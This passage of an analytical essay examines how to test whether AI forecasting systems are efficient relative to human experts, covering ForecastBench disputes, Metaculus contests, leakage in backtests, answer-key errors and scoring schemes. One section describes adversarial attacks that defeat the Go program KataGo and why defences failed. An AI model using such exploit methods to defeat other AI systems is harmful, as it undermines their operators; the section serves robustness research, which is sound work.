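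Selection can also make the AI side look better than it is. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a survey respondent points out that ForecastBench tests several AI systems every two weeks, so that "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If ten systems were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and luck affected all eleven scores equally and independently, the probability that at least one system would rank above the superforecasters would be 10/11. Real systems answer the same questions and therefore share some of their luck, which lowers this probability, but ForecastBench has far more than ten entries. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of its scores, counts 527.

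### The dispute over ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning and give a final answer. The institute tested the hypothesis that this system and the superforecasters are equally accurate and obtained a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

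The data with a p-value of 0.41 show almost no sign of a gap, while those with a p-value of 0.14 point weakly towards a real one. In the second case, the lack of statistical significance may be due more to limited data than to parity.

ForecastBench gives equal weight to questions generated from statistical series, such as share prices, and questions taken from prediction platforms. AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on the statistical questions by May. On the platform questions, superforecasters led the nearest AI entrant 80.3 to 75.8 in March, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions too.

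The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so the humans and the current systems had answered different questions, and it had to adjust statistically for how hard each set was. It acknowledged that this adjustment "grows less reliable over time". The confidence intervals also overlapped a good deal, and the institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

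A human baseline from 2024 can change even if no human makes a new forecast. *The Copier Line* points out that the superforecasters' difficulty-adjusted score has not changed since July 2024, but their published index fell 4.7 points in four months because the anchor that the benchmark uses for rescaling rose by 36.9%. Anyone who compares an AI score from one month with a human score from another may be measuring the rescaling.

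Good Judgment replied within weeks. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments, charities and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, objects to the comparator because the institute collected the human forecasts only once, in July 2024, and the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little. The company says discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work, and cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals.

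The first complaint is hard to dispute, since the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats. The complaint about teams is probably right that discussion would improve the benchmark, but the trials don't show by how much. They compared teams with individuals, whereas the benchmark uses the median of many individuals, which already has some of the advantage that a team has over one person.

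A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post on the benchmark, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, complained that the median of a crowd was too strong a comparator for one language model. The reader proposed comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd with a crowd. The complaint has less force against the July result, because Cassi's system is a small crowd of models. But it still applies to anyone who treats the leaderboard as a comparison between a language model and a person. The same human median can be too strong or too weak a comparator, depending on the claim.

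If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters' median on the same questions but sometimes gave different answers, it would still not be efficient relative to the superforecasters, by the argument in the previous section.

The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026, which would remove the problem of the old baseline. Harford wrote in October that the institute was still gathering human forecasts. Alexander talked to people there before publishing *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) on 19 November, but he still relied on the July result when he wrote that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. Good Judgment expects a new round with the same design only to "reset the clock", and would prefer a continuing contest in which both sides update their forecasts and real decision-makers propose the questions.

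### Interest rates: level with the market, behind the superforecasters

Good Judgment thought the most useful outside evidence came from the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, the newspaper tested the system on decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep later knowledge out of its forecasts, and the system matched the market. Harford likewise writes that AI systems do no better or worse than the market on rate decisions.

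This may be because the system relied heavily on trackers of market prices, according to its own explanation before the April 2026 meeting. If a system mostly copies the market, its errors are mostly the market's errors, so anyone who can systematically beat the market can predict them.

Superforecasters may be able to beat the market. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* summarises another *Financial Times* article, which found their forecasts of Federal Reserve decisions 30% more accurate on average than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. The newspaper described them as "a group of laypeople", so this is also a case of selected generalists beating a market full of specialists. Together, the two articles suggest that the AI system would look about as good as humans if the comparator were traders, and worse if it were superforecasters.

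The evidence is thin, though, because the Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year and the test covers little more than a dozen decisions. Good Judgment emphasises the cut of September 2025, when superforecasters held at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%. If the market was at 92%, its squared error was 0.0064 and the superforecasters' was zero. But had there been no cut, the superforecasters' squared error would have exceeded the market's by 0.154, enough to cancel a 0.0064 advantage on each of 24 correct calls. It takes a long record to distinguish justified certainty from overconfidence, and Good Judgment is reporting a result that favours its own forecasters.

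### Professionals against bots, on the same questions

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by having professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same season of its FutureEval contests. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. For most questions, the analysts take the median forecast of ten professionals and that of ten bots. They choose the ten bots by their results on other questions, which only bots answered, so a bot can't be chosen for lucky forecasts on the questions used in the comparison.

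The scores below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and, for the summer, from Wilson. A negative score means the professionals did better. The summer interval is an approximation calculated from the p-value of 0.935.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
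| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The bots did not gain on the professionals over the first four seasons, but they had nearly closed the gap by spring 2026. Good Judgment's July reply cited a statement by Metaculus that professionals had led every contest "by a large margin". That was true of most earlier seasons, but not of the spring season, whose results Metaculus published in September.

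The results of Metaculus's comparisons between AI and professionals depend heavily on how it assembles the AI team. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals' team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. AI can therefore appear nearly tied with the professionals or clearly worse, depending on whether the analysts first selected the good bots.

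Comparing individuals gives yet another answer. Wilson reports that professionals took the top four places in the summer, so four of the ten professionals beat every bot, although the teams were nearly level. This is consistent with the team result because only six professionals finished in the top ten, and the other four finished behind several bots.

The professionals' lead at the top is more impressive than it looks, since 274 bots had far more chances than ten professionals to produce a lucky winner. But it depends partly on ranking individuals by total points, which penalises anyone who skips questions. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot on total points. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, came fifteenth after answering only 71 of the 99 shared questions, but its average of 23.2 points per question would have put it fifth, ahead of six professionals. That average may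 well be lucky, and a bot that fails to answer is less useful to anyone who needs a forecast. Still, the ranking mixes reliability in answering with judgment, and a test of whether people can predict a system's errors should measure them separately.

Even counting how many questions each side won can mislead. The professionals' team did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the average scores were close.

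These contests are better evidence about present-day humans than ForecastBench is, but they don't address Good Judgment's complaint about teams. Analysts create the contests' "teams" afterwards by statistically combining individual forecasts, which is different from having people debate the questions together.

Open tournaments provide weaker evidence. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup in late August, including first. He thought such results were more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. His caution is more credible because he works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Cup and would benefit from a stronger claim about AI performance.

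### Tools, time, pay and updating

de Neufville also notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. A comparator who may use AI is a person plus a machine, and if that pair predicts the errors of the system under test, the machine may deserve the credit. One way to find out is to run the assistant alone on the same questions and see how much the person adds. Banning AI gives a cleaner result about unaided people, but a less useful one for an organisation whose experts all have a chatbot open.

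Testers also have to decide whether the experts may use the system under test. If experts read its answer before forming their own view, they may move towards it and reveal less about its errors, as happened with the language models in Tiwari and colleagues' study. Testers face a similar decision about statistical tools. An analyst with the system's past forecasts and a spreadsheet might discover in an afternoon that it always underestimates turnout in local elections, which an equally knowledgeable colleague without the records would never notice.

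The amount of time experts are given can also reverse the verdict. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. Suppose a forecast is wrong because of a clause on page 60 of a company filing. An expert with ten minutes will not find the clause, so the system will look efficient, but the same expert may find it every time if given two days. Both results would be correct, but for different comparators. A ten-minute limit is appropriate for a clinic where doctors have ten minutes per patient, but a test of whether people could predict the errors at all should allow much more time.

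Giving the experts more time costs money. Alexander estimates that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, which tempts testers to use volunteers or pay a small flat fee. People with no reason to look hard for the system's errors will miss some, which makes the system seem more efficient than it is. Paying for accuracy helps, but a single large prize for first place among hundreds of entrants rewards gambling, because a careful forecaster rarely finishes first. Entrants may then report more extreme probabilities than they believe, which makes their disagreements with the system harder to interpret. Paying each person according to their own Brier score avoids this, since they maximise their expected pay by reporting what they believe.

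The rules for updating forecasts need the most care. If the system forecasts on 1 March and an expert may revise until 20 March, the expert will appear to predict the system's errors just by reading nearly three weeks of news. Comparing forecasts made at the same moment, and rerunning the system whenever the humans revise, avoids this problem. But if an organisation runs its system once a quarter and never refreshes the forecasts in between, a test that forbids updating would miss the value of what its experts learn later. The organisation might still do better to run the system more often than to pay people to correct it.

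### What a claim of efficiency must state about its comparator

- Who the people are, how many took part, and what experience or forecasting record qualified them.
- When and how the testers chose them. If the claim is about "the best" people, the choice must rest on questions other than the ones in the test.
- Whether the comparator is one person, a mean or median, or a team that discussed the questions, and whether the analysts also looked for information in the individual forecasts.
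- Which statistical tools, past records and AI models the people could use, and whether they could consult the system under test before giving their own view.
- How long they had for each question, and how long they actually spent.
- What they earned, and whether it depended on their accuracy, on their rank or on neither.
- The dates of the human forecasts and of the system's, and whether either side could revise.
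- What share of the questions each person and system answered, and how the scoring treated the ones they skipped.
- Which version of the system took part, and how many other versions or systems the testers tried before settling on it.

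## Choosing the questions and what each side may see

After choosing the people, testers need questions on which those people could show that the system's errors are predictable. Some domains offer few such questions. In the others, the result can depend on how testers pick the questions and what they let each side see.

### Domains that allow a test

Every test of efficiency compares forecasts with outcomes, so people must be able to agree on the outcome. They can easily agree on the rainfall at a weather station, but not on whether relations between two countries have improved. If the expert and the judge share a view of what counts as improvement, the expert will seem to predict the system's errors just by reading the question as the judge does. Company accounts can also be revised after they are published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues,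 2025) mentions that the energy company Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases do not give the original values. A question about earnings should therefore name the source and date of the figure that will settle it.

The questions also need to resolve soon. An organisation may care most about a ten-year forecast, but it will probably have replaced the system several times before that forecast resolves.

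The test should include many similar cases, but cases that depend on the same event provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose an expert thinks a certain party will win an election, and therefore disagrees with the system on fifty questions about next year's policies. If the party wins, the expert may be right on all fifty because of one good guess. Benchmarks have the same weakness. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system that assumes a winner in the US presidential election has a better chance of topping a leaderboard than one that reports honest probabilities.

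The forecast should not affect the outcome. If a system puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 80%, doctors give antibiotics and the patient stays well, the forecast looks too high, though it may have been right about the risk without treatment. An expert who called every alarming forecast too high would then appear to predict the system's errors. Weather forecasts don't have this problem. It is worse in lending, where a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

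### Leakage in tests on past events

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often use backtesting, in which they give a system questions that already have answers and ask it to forecast as if from an earlier date. The main danger is leakage, in which information from after that date reaches the system. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes the most obvious form, in which a language model recalls the outcome from its training data. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't work, because it cannot reliably date the information it learned in training.

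Leakage usually makes a system look more efficient than it is. A system with access to the answer makes no errors for an expert to predict, even on the kinds of question where it would err if it had to forecast.

Testers often try to prevent this by using only events after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data supposedly end. But developers publish that date to tell users when a model's knowledge may be out of date, and the model may still know about later events. Paleka and colleagues told a 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had an official cutoff of October 2023, that its cutoff was November. The model then gave the correct date of a mid-November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, though it may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. The model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer hasn't added newer facts to the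 instructions that accompany every conversation.

Search tools can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", restricted the results to pages from before 2020, and got pages about US politics, although the date had no strong association with politics until 2021. One page had the wrong date. Another, which explained how the Electoral College works, may well have been old, but the search engine probably ranked it highly because of later events. A filter that removes pages containing later facts would not remove such a page.

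The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a test includes only questions that have already resolved, and one of them, written in 2021, asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. A system that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that a system could use this kind of reasoning to answer at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues.

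In an efficiency test, the same flaw can also make a good system look bad. Suppose a system correctly gives each of 100 events a 20% probability of happening before 2036. By 2026, five have happened. Only those five questions have answers, all of them yes, so the mean residual is +0.8. An expert who called every forecast too low would appear to have found a large exploitable error. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which testers could have confirmed any possible answer by the time of the test, which removes both problems.

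Questions that researchers write from news reports after the events are biased in another way, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. It is hard to imagine anyone asking that beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

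Answers can leak to human experts too. A doctor who reviews last year's cases may remember how some of them turned out, or half remember without realising it.

Live questions avoid these forms of leakage because everyone commits to a forecast before the answer exists. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes ForecastBench's results, says the benchmark has no risk of contamination from training data for this reason. The drawback is waiting months for the answers. A reasonable compromise is to use past cases to form hypotheses about where the system goes wrong, then test the promising ones on live questions.

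### Sampled, chosen and adversarial cases

An organisation that wants to know how much its experts could improve a system's forecasts should sample cases from the system's ordinary use. Public benchmarks rarely match that use. In the ForecastBench question set that Paleka and colleagues examined, half of the 6,402 questions came from a database of armed conflicts, and half of the Polymarket questions were about sport. According to *The Copier Line*, the market price is within five percentage points of 0 or 100% for half of the benchmark's market questions, which leaves little for anyone to correct.

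A fair sample can still miss a serious weakness. Suppose a system's forecasts are 30 points too low, on average, on a recognisable 1% of questions. Correcting this bias would lower the overall Brier score by only 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009. A random sample of 300 questions would include about three from that group, while a specialist who knows where to look could collect fifty.

Letting the human expert choose the cases is a legitimate test of efficiency as long as the expert chooses before the outcomes are known. The choice is then information available beforehand, so if the system is efficient, its mean residual is zero on whatever cases the expert picks. The chosen cases exaggerate how much any weakness they reveal matters overall. To estimate how often the weakness comes up, testers can ask the expert to write down what the cases have in common, then count how often that description fits cases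 in an ordinary sample.

Testers can go further and build cases to make the system fail. These cases show whether a weakness exists, but they are even weaker evidence of how often it comes up.

### KataGo

The Go program KataGo is very strong in ordinary use but fails on cases built to defeat it. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned mainly by playing against itself. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start. In the deciding game he also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*.

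Earlier versions of the Go program KataGo lost to a much weaker player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to exploit a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program won 97% of 1,000 games, even with KataGo at a setting the researchers estimated to be much stronger than the best humans. It also played more than 2,300 games against members of the public and ranked as a novice.

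The attack relies on one type of position. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the method from the attacking program's games. Using it without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on a public Go server, and also won after giving the bot three, five and nine extra stones at the start. With nine extra stones, a human professional would beat practically any opponent.

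KataGo estimates its own chance of winning, and here its estimates were wrong as well as its moves. In games it lost to the attacking program, it typically put its chance above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. If it forecasts a 99% chance of winning and then loses, the residual is −0.99, and someone who recognised the ring could have predicted most of that residual.

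An earlier attack, which led KataGo to pass when passing would lose the game under the rules in use, gives a more exact figure. Wang and colleagues ran 250 games in which KataGo played without its usual search through future moves. KataGo won only three of them, although after its last move in every game it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. Its mean residual was about −0.98.

Professionals and enthusiasts had played against KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that self-play training is a likely cause. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so the opponent can't exploit it.

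In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to include ring positions in its training. This worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against one later version. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the same version, even with KataGo searching much more deeply. Tseng and colleagues had a similar experience with all three defences they studied:

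- The developers kept adding ring positions to KataGo's training, but a new attacker still won 56% of its games against the version of May 2024, with KataGo set to search very deeply.
- Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the attacks it had trained against, but a fresh attacker won 81% of its games at a moderate search setting, after using less than 5% as much computing power in training.
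- They also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and it too lost to ring attacks.

After developers fix an exploitable error, testers should let people look for new versions of it, because good results on the old cases may only mean that the system has learned those cases.

The KataGo versions that lost were clearly not efficient if the domain is every legal Go position and the comparator is an expert who has studied the attack. In ordinary games between professionals, the ring positions are presumably rare, and a professional who disagreed with KataGo's estimate would usually be wrong. Adversarial cases matter most in domains where someone gains by creating them, such as fraud detection, where fraudsters can learn what the detector misses. They matter less in weather forecasting, because the weather doesn't adapt to the model.

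### What each side knows

Suppose a radiologist says that a system's estimates of cancer risk are too low for certain patients, and is right too often for luck to explain it. If both saw only the scans, the system failed to use something in them. If the radiologist had also met the patients, the system may have used the scans perfectly. The system is not efficient relative to the radiologist in either case, but in the first it needs better training, while in the second it may need only the radiologist's notes. If the notes can't convey what the radiologist noticed, the hospital will still need the radiologist.

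To test whether a radiologist's advantage over the system comes from private information, testers can ask the radiologist for one forecast after seeing the scan and another after meeting the patient. If only the later forecast predicts the system's errors, the advantage comes from what the radiologist learned by meeting the patient.

Giving a human and a model the same documents does not equalise what they already know, so it is hard to give them equal evidence. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with and without web search. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with search and 46 without. Many of the problems rely on formulas from the literature, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised much of that literature. A human has a similar advantage if they remember comparable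 cases from their own career.

The person who writes a test case always has private information about it. The one problem that Astra failed with web access showed a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. The problem's author had started from the equation, so they could perhaps have predicted that the system would fail, but another physicist given only the curve might have done no better. People who write test cases should therefore not serve as the comparator on their own cases.

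Testers can add a third condition, in which the system reads the experts' arguments and may revise its forecasts. Suppose the system gives each event in a set a 30% chance, experts argue for 60%, and 45% of the events happen.

| The system's revised forecast | Mean residual | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.15 | The system ignored a useful argument |
| 45% | 0 | The system gave the argument the right weight |
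| 60% | −0.15 | The system gave way too easily |

In every row, the system was not efficient before it read the arguments. If it moves to 45%, the experts are still useful as a source of arguments, but nobody needs to adjust the forecast afterwards. If it moves to 60%, the experts' arguments have replaced one predictable error with another. If it stays at 30%, the experts can still predict the error after explaining it to the system. That is a worse failure than lacking the information, unless the experts left out part of what they knew.

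Chandra and colleagues believe human feedback would substantially improve the accuracy of even the weakest systems they tested, but they did not test this belief.

### Systems that have seen human forecasts

A system can match a crowd's accuracy by copying the crowd. This is possible even on live questions, because people often publish their forecasts long before the outcome. Paleka and colleagues cite a question about AI's performance in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that people had been betting on and discussing since May 2023. A system with a search tool can find the current market price in seconds.

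For its market questions, ForecastBench deliberately gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. It also runs its own models on the same questions without the price, and *The Copier Line* used the comparison in August 2026 to work out how much seeing the price helped.

| Forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 50 |
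| The benchmark's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The benchmark's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied unchanged | 70.93 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the models did little better than someone who answered 50% to every question. With it, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored higher by repeating the price, so the 68.1 alone overstates their forecasting skill. The earlier proof showed that an efficient system is at least as accurate as any forecast its comparator can make. The models are therefore not efficient relative to anyone who can read the price. Missing information doesn't explain this result, because the models had the price too.

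The superforecasters also saw the price, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Their score is therefore best compared with 70.93 rather than 50. The same applies to the score of Cassi AI's system, which appeared to match them (see the previous section).

A close match with the market price does not prove that a system copied it. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. But a good forecaster working alone would often agree with a good market, especially on questions that are nearly settled.

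Copying can make an efficiency test circular. If a system repeats the median forecast of the same experts who serve as its comparator, and that median is well calibrated, then the median cannot predict the system's errors. The system passes only because the median is being compared with itself. Testers should therefore hide the comparator's forecasts from the system until it has answered. It is worth running the system both with and without other public forecasts, such as market prices. The run with them shows how the system performs for an organisation that can look up the prices anyway, and the run without them shows how much the system can work out for itself. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving systems the market data openly and measuring how much they improve on the crowd.

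### Errors in the answer key

The system may be right even when an expert and the answer key both disagree with it. Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had made errors on several more of the physics problems. They checked with the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these mistakes, all of Astra's answers to those problems turned out to be right.

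Other physics benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test. Graders had rejected the answers to 98 of them. The auditors attributed 86 rejections to errors in the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model. After they removed the 86 questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%. Some of that rise was probably automatic, because the auditors removed only questions with rejected answers. A question with a wrong key stayed in if the key happened to match a wrong answer.

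A faulty answer key is especially dangerous in an efficiency test because experts often make the same mistakes. If the comparator and whoever wrote the key learned the same faulty approximation, the comparator will say the system's answer is too high, the key will appear to confirm this, and the test will record an exploitable error that doesn't exist.

The recorded answers to forecasting questions can also be wrong. An earlier study by Paleka and others found error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool determined the outcomes. These errors matter most for forecasts near 0 or 100%. Suppose a system correctly gives a 2% probability to each of many events, and the recorded outcome is wrong 3% of the time in either direction. About 4.9% of the events will be recorded as having happened (0.02 × 0.97 + 0.98 × 0.03). Anyone who claims that the system's low forecasts should all be about three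 points higher will then seem to have found a systematic bias.

Testers should have a reviewer re-examine the cases that count most heavily against the system, without telling the reviewer which answer is the system's. They should also have a random sample of the remaining cases re-examined. If they check only the system's apparent errors, they will correct the mistakes in the answer key that hurt the system and leave the ones that help it.

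## Asking experts to predict the direction of the system's errors

The most direct test is to show the experts the system's forecasts and ask which are too high and which are too low. If the system is efficient relative to the experts, their answers won't help anyone predict its errors.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the forecasts. Save each one with its date, the version of the system and the information the system had, so that nobody can change a forecast after an expert objects to it.
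2. Show the forecasts to the experts, along with whatever evidence the test allows. The experts should work separately, so that they are less likely to share mistakes.
3. Ask each expert to mark every forecast "too high", "too low" or "no opinion", with a confidence rating and preferably a reason.
4. Lock the answers before anyone knows the outcomes.
5. When the questions resolve, compare the answers with the residuals.

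Because this test shows experts the system's forecasts, their own estimates may move towards them. Testers can check for this by shifting a few forecasts by, say, 15 percentage points. They should tell the experts that some forecasts have been altered, but not which. If the experts rarely object to the altered forecasts, then it is only weak evidence of efficiency that they don't object to the real ones.

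### Scoring the answers

For yes-or-no events, the share of residual signs that experts predict correctly doesn't show whether they can find flaws in the system's forecasts, because the more likely sign is easy to guess even when the forecast is perfect. An expert who says "too low" about every forecast above 50% and "too high" about every forecast below it will be right more often than not, even against a perfect system.

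A better score takes account of the size of the residual. Let *s* be +1 if the expert says "too low", −1 if they say "too high" and 0 if they have no opinion. The signed residual is then *s*(*y* − *p*), where *p* is the forecast and *y* is the outcome. If the system is efficient, the residual averages zero over any set of cases that the expert could have picked out beforehand. That includes the cases they call too low and the cases they call too high, and multiplying by +1 or −1 leaves an average of zero unchanged:

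E[*s*(*y* − *p*)] = E[*s* × E[*y* − *p* | what the expert knew]] = E[*s* × 0] = 0.

Suppose two experts, Dana and Omar, judge the same six forecasts.

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Residual | Dana's view | Dana's signed residual | Omar's view | Omar's signed residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yes | +0.05 | Too low | +0.05 | No opinion | 0 |
| 90% | Yes | +0.10 | Too low | +0.10 | Too high | −0.10 |
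| 90% | No | −0.90 | Too low | −0.90 | Too high | +0.90 |
| 85% | Yes | +0.15 | Too low | +0.15 | Too high | −0.15 |
| 10% | No | −0.10 | Too high | +0.10 | No opinion | 0 |
| 5% | No | −0.05 | Too high | +0.05 | Too low | −0.05 |
| Total | | | | −0.45 | | +0.60 |

Dana was right about the sign five times out of six, and Omar only once out of four. But Dana's signed residuals average −0.075, while Omar's average +0.15 over the four forecasts he objected to.

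The total is the number of correct calls minus the number the expert should expect if the system's probabilities are right. Dana should expect 0.95 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.85 + 0.9 + 0.95 = 5.45 correct calls and got five, slightly fewer than expected. Omar should expect only 0.4 and got one. Neither result means much, because both depend on the one surprising event, and a real test needs far more cases. If the system's probabilities were right and the events were unrelated, luck would typically move Omar's total by about 0.6 in either direction.

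The average signed residual also measures how much the experts' objections could improve the forecasts. If it is *m* over the forecasts they objected to, moving each of those forecasts by *m* in the direction the experts indicated lowers the forecasts' average Brier score by *m*², as in the earlier example of 1,000 forecasts at 70%.

An average well below zero counts against efficiency as much as one well above it. If experts are reliably wrong about the direction of the system's errors, anyone can improve its forecasts by adjusting them the opposite way from what the experts suggest.

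Testers should also report the average residual separately for the "too low" and "too high" calls. If all of a system's forecasts are three points too low, an expert who always says "too low" will average +0.03 without studying any cases. The system has failed the test, but the organisation can fix it without the expert by adding three points to every forecast. General overconfidence can also be corrected without an expert. The experts' judgment of individual cases matters only if, among forecasts with similar probabilities, the average residual is higher where they said "too low" than where they said "too high".

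### Letting experts pass

Experts often know something about a few cases and nothing about the rest. Suppose a system gives 50% to each of 200 events, and an expert knows that 20 of them have a 70% chance. If the expert disagrees with the system only on those 20, they should get about 14 right, four more than they would by guessing. That total typically varies by about two through chance. If testers require a prediction for all 200, the expert has to guess on the other 180. The expert should still get four more right than by guessing, but the total now typically varies by about seven, which could easily hide the difference.

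Testers should score an abstention as zero and report the average signed residual both over the expert's objections and over all forecasts. In this example it is 0.2 over the 20 objections, which shows how wrong the forecasts are when the expert objects. Over all 200 forecasts it is 0.02, which also reflects how rarely the expert objects. Correcting those 20 forecasts by 0.2 would lower the Brier score for the whole set by a tenth of 0.2², or 0.004.

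An expert who abstains on every question will average exactly zero, which is no evidence that the system is efficient. It therefore helps to offer both "looks about right" and "can't judge" as answers. Both score zero, but only the first suggests that the expert looked for an error and didn't find one. Experts must also abstain before the outcome is known, because if they can withdraw their less confident predictions afterwards, they will tend to withdraw the ones that turned out wrong.

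The confidence rating needs a clear meaning. An expert who is "90% sure" that a forecast is too low might mean that the event has a 90% chance of happening, or that the forecast should certainly be a little higher. Testers can make the question clearer by asking how far off the forecast seems (a few percentage points, about ten, or more than twenty). They can then give the larger objections more weight. If the system is efficient, the weighted average of its errors in the predicted direction still has an expected value of zero, because the weights depend only on what the expert said before the outcome was known.

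The way experts are paid can distort their answers. If they earn a bonus for every correct call, Dana's strategy pays best against an accurate system. If their pay rises and falls with the signed residual, they do best by objecting in the direction they think the forecast is wrong. Subtracting a small charge for each objection, such as 0.05, gives them a reason to object only when they think the forecast is off by more than five percentage points.

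### Estimates of quantities

Counting correct calls can work for quantities, such as next month's sales, but only if the system reports medians. The outcome is equally likely to fall above or below a correct median, so if the system is efficient, the expert's calls will be right half the time, whatever the expert knows. Someone with no useful information would get at least 60 out of 100 right only about 3% of the time. This is a sign test, so a few very large errors can't dominate the result.

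If the system reports averages instead, counting the expert's correct calls can mislead as badly as it does for yes-or-no events. Suppose a type of repair costs $1,000 nine times in ten and $11,000 the tenth time, for an average of $2,000. A system that always estimates $2,000 is right on average, but an expert who always says "too high" will be right 90% of the time. Scoring by the signed residual correctly shows that the expert has no advantage, because nine gains of $1,000 cancel one loss of $9,000.

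The signed residual is also misleading if the system reports medians. Repair costs like these have a long upper tail, so the average outcome is above the median, and an expert who always says "too low" will get a positive average score even if the system's medians are perfect. Testers therefore need to tell the system whether to report a median or an average, and use the matching score.

The sign test also fails for small whole numbers. If a ward has no falls on 60% of days and one fall on the other 40%, the median is zero. The number of falls can't be negative, so whenever an estimate of zero is wrong, "too low" is the correct prediction. It is better to ask for the probability of at least one fall and use the signed residual.

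### Predicting failure and predicting direction

People can often predict that a system's error on a question will be large without knowing its direction. If a system gives a 50% chance of heads on a coin toss, its squared error will be 0.25, which is large, but nobody can predict whether the residual will be positive or negative. A system whose probabilities reflect its uncertainty can therefore make predictably large errors and still be efficient.

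When a system gives answers instead of probabilities, experts' predictions should be judged against the confidence it states in those answers. Suppose a system answers 100 hard chemistry questions and gives each answer a 20% chance of being right. An expert who predicts that every answer will be wrong should be right about 80 times, but the system's estimates already implied that. If the system had given the same answers a 90% chance, the expert would have found a large exploitable error.

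Testers can turn a prediction that the system will fail into a prediction about the direction of its error by treating "the answer is correct" as the event and the system's stated confidence as the forecast. An expert who thinks the system is too sure of an answer marks the forecast "too high", and testers score that prediction like any other. If the system states no confidence, a prediction that it will fail doesn't show a directional error. The expert also has to say how it will fail, such as whether a number will be too high or which wrong answer the system will give.

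### What people can foresee

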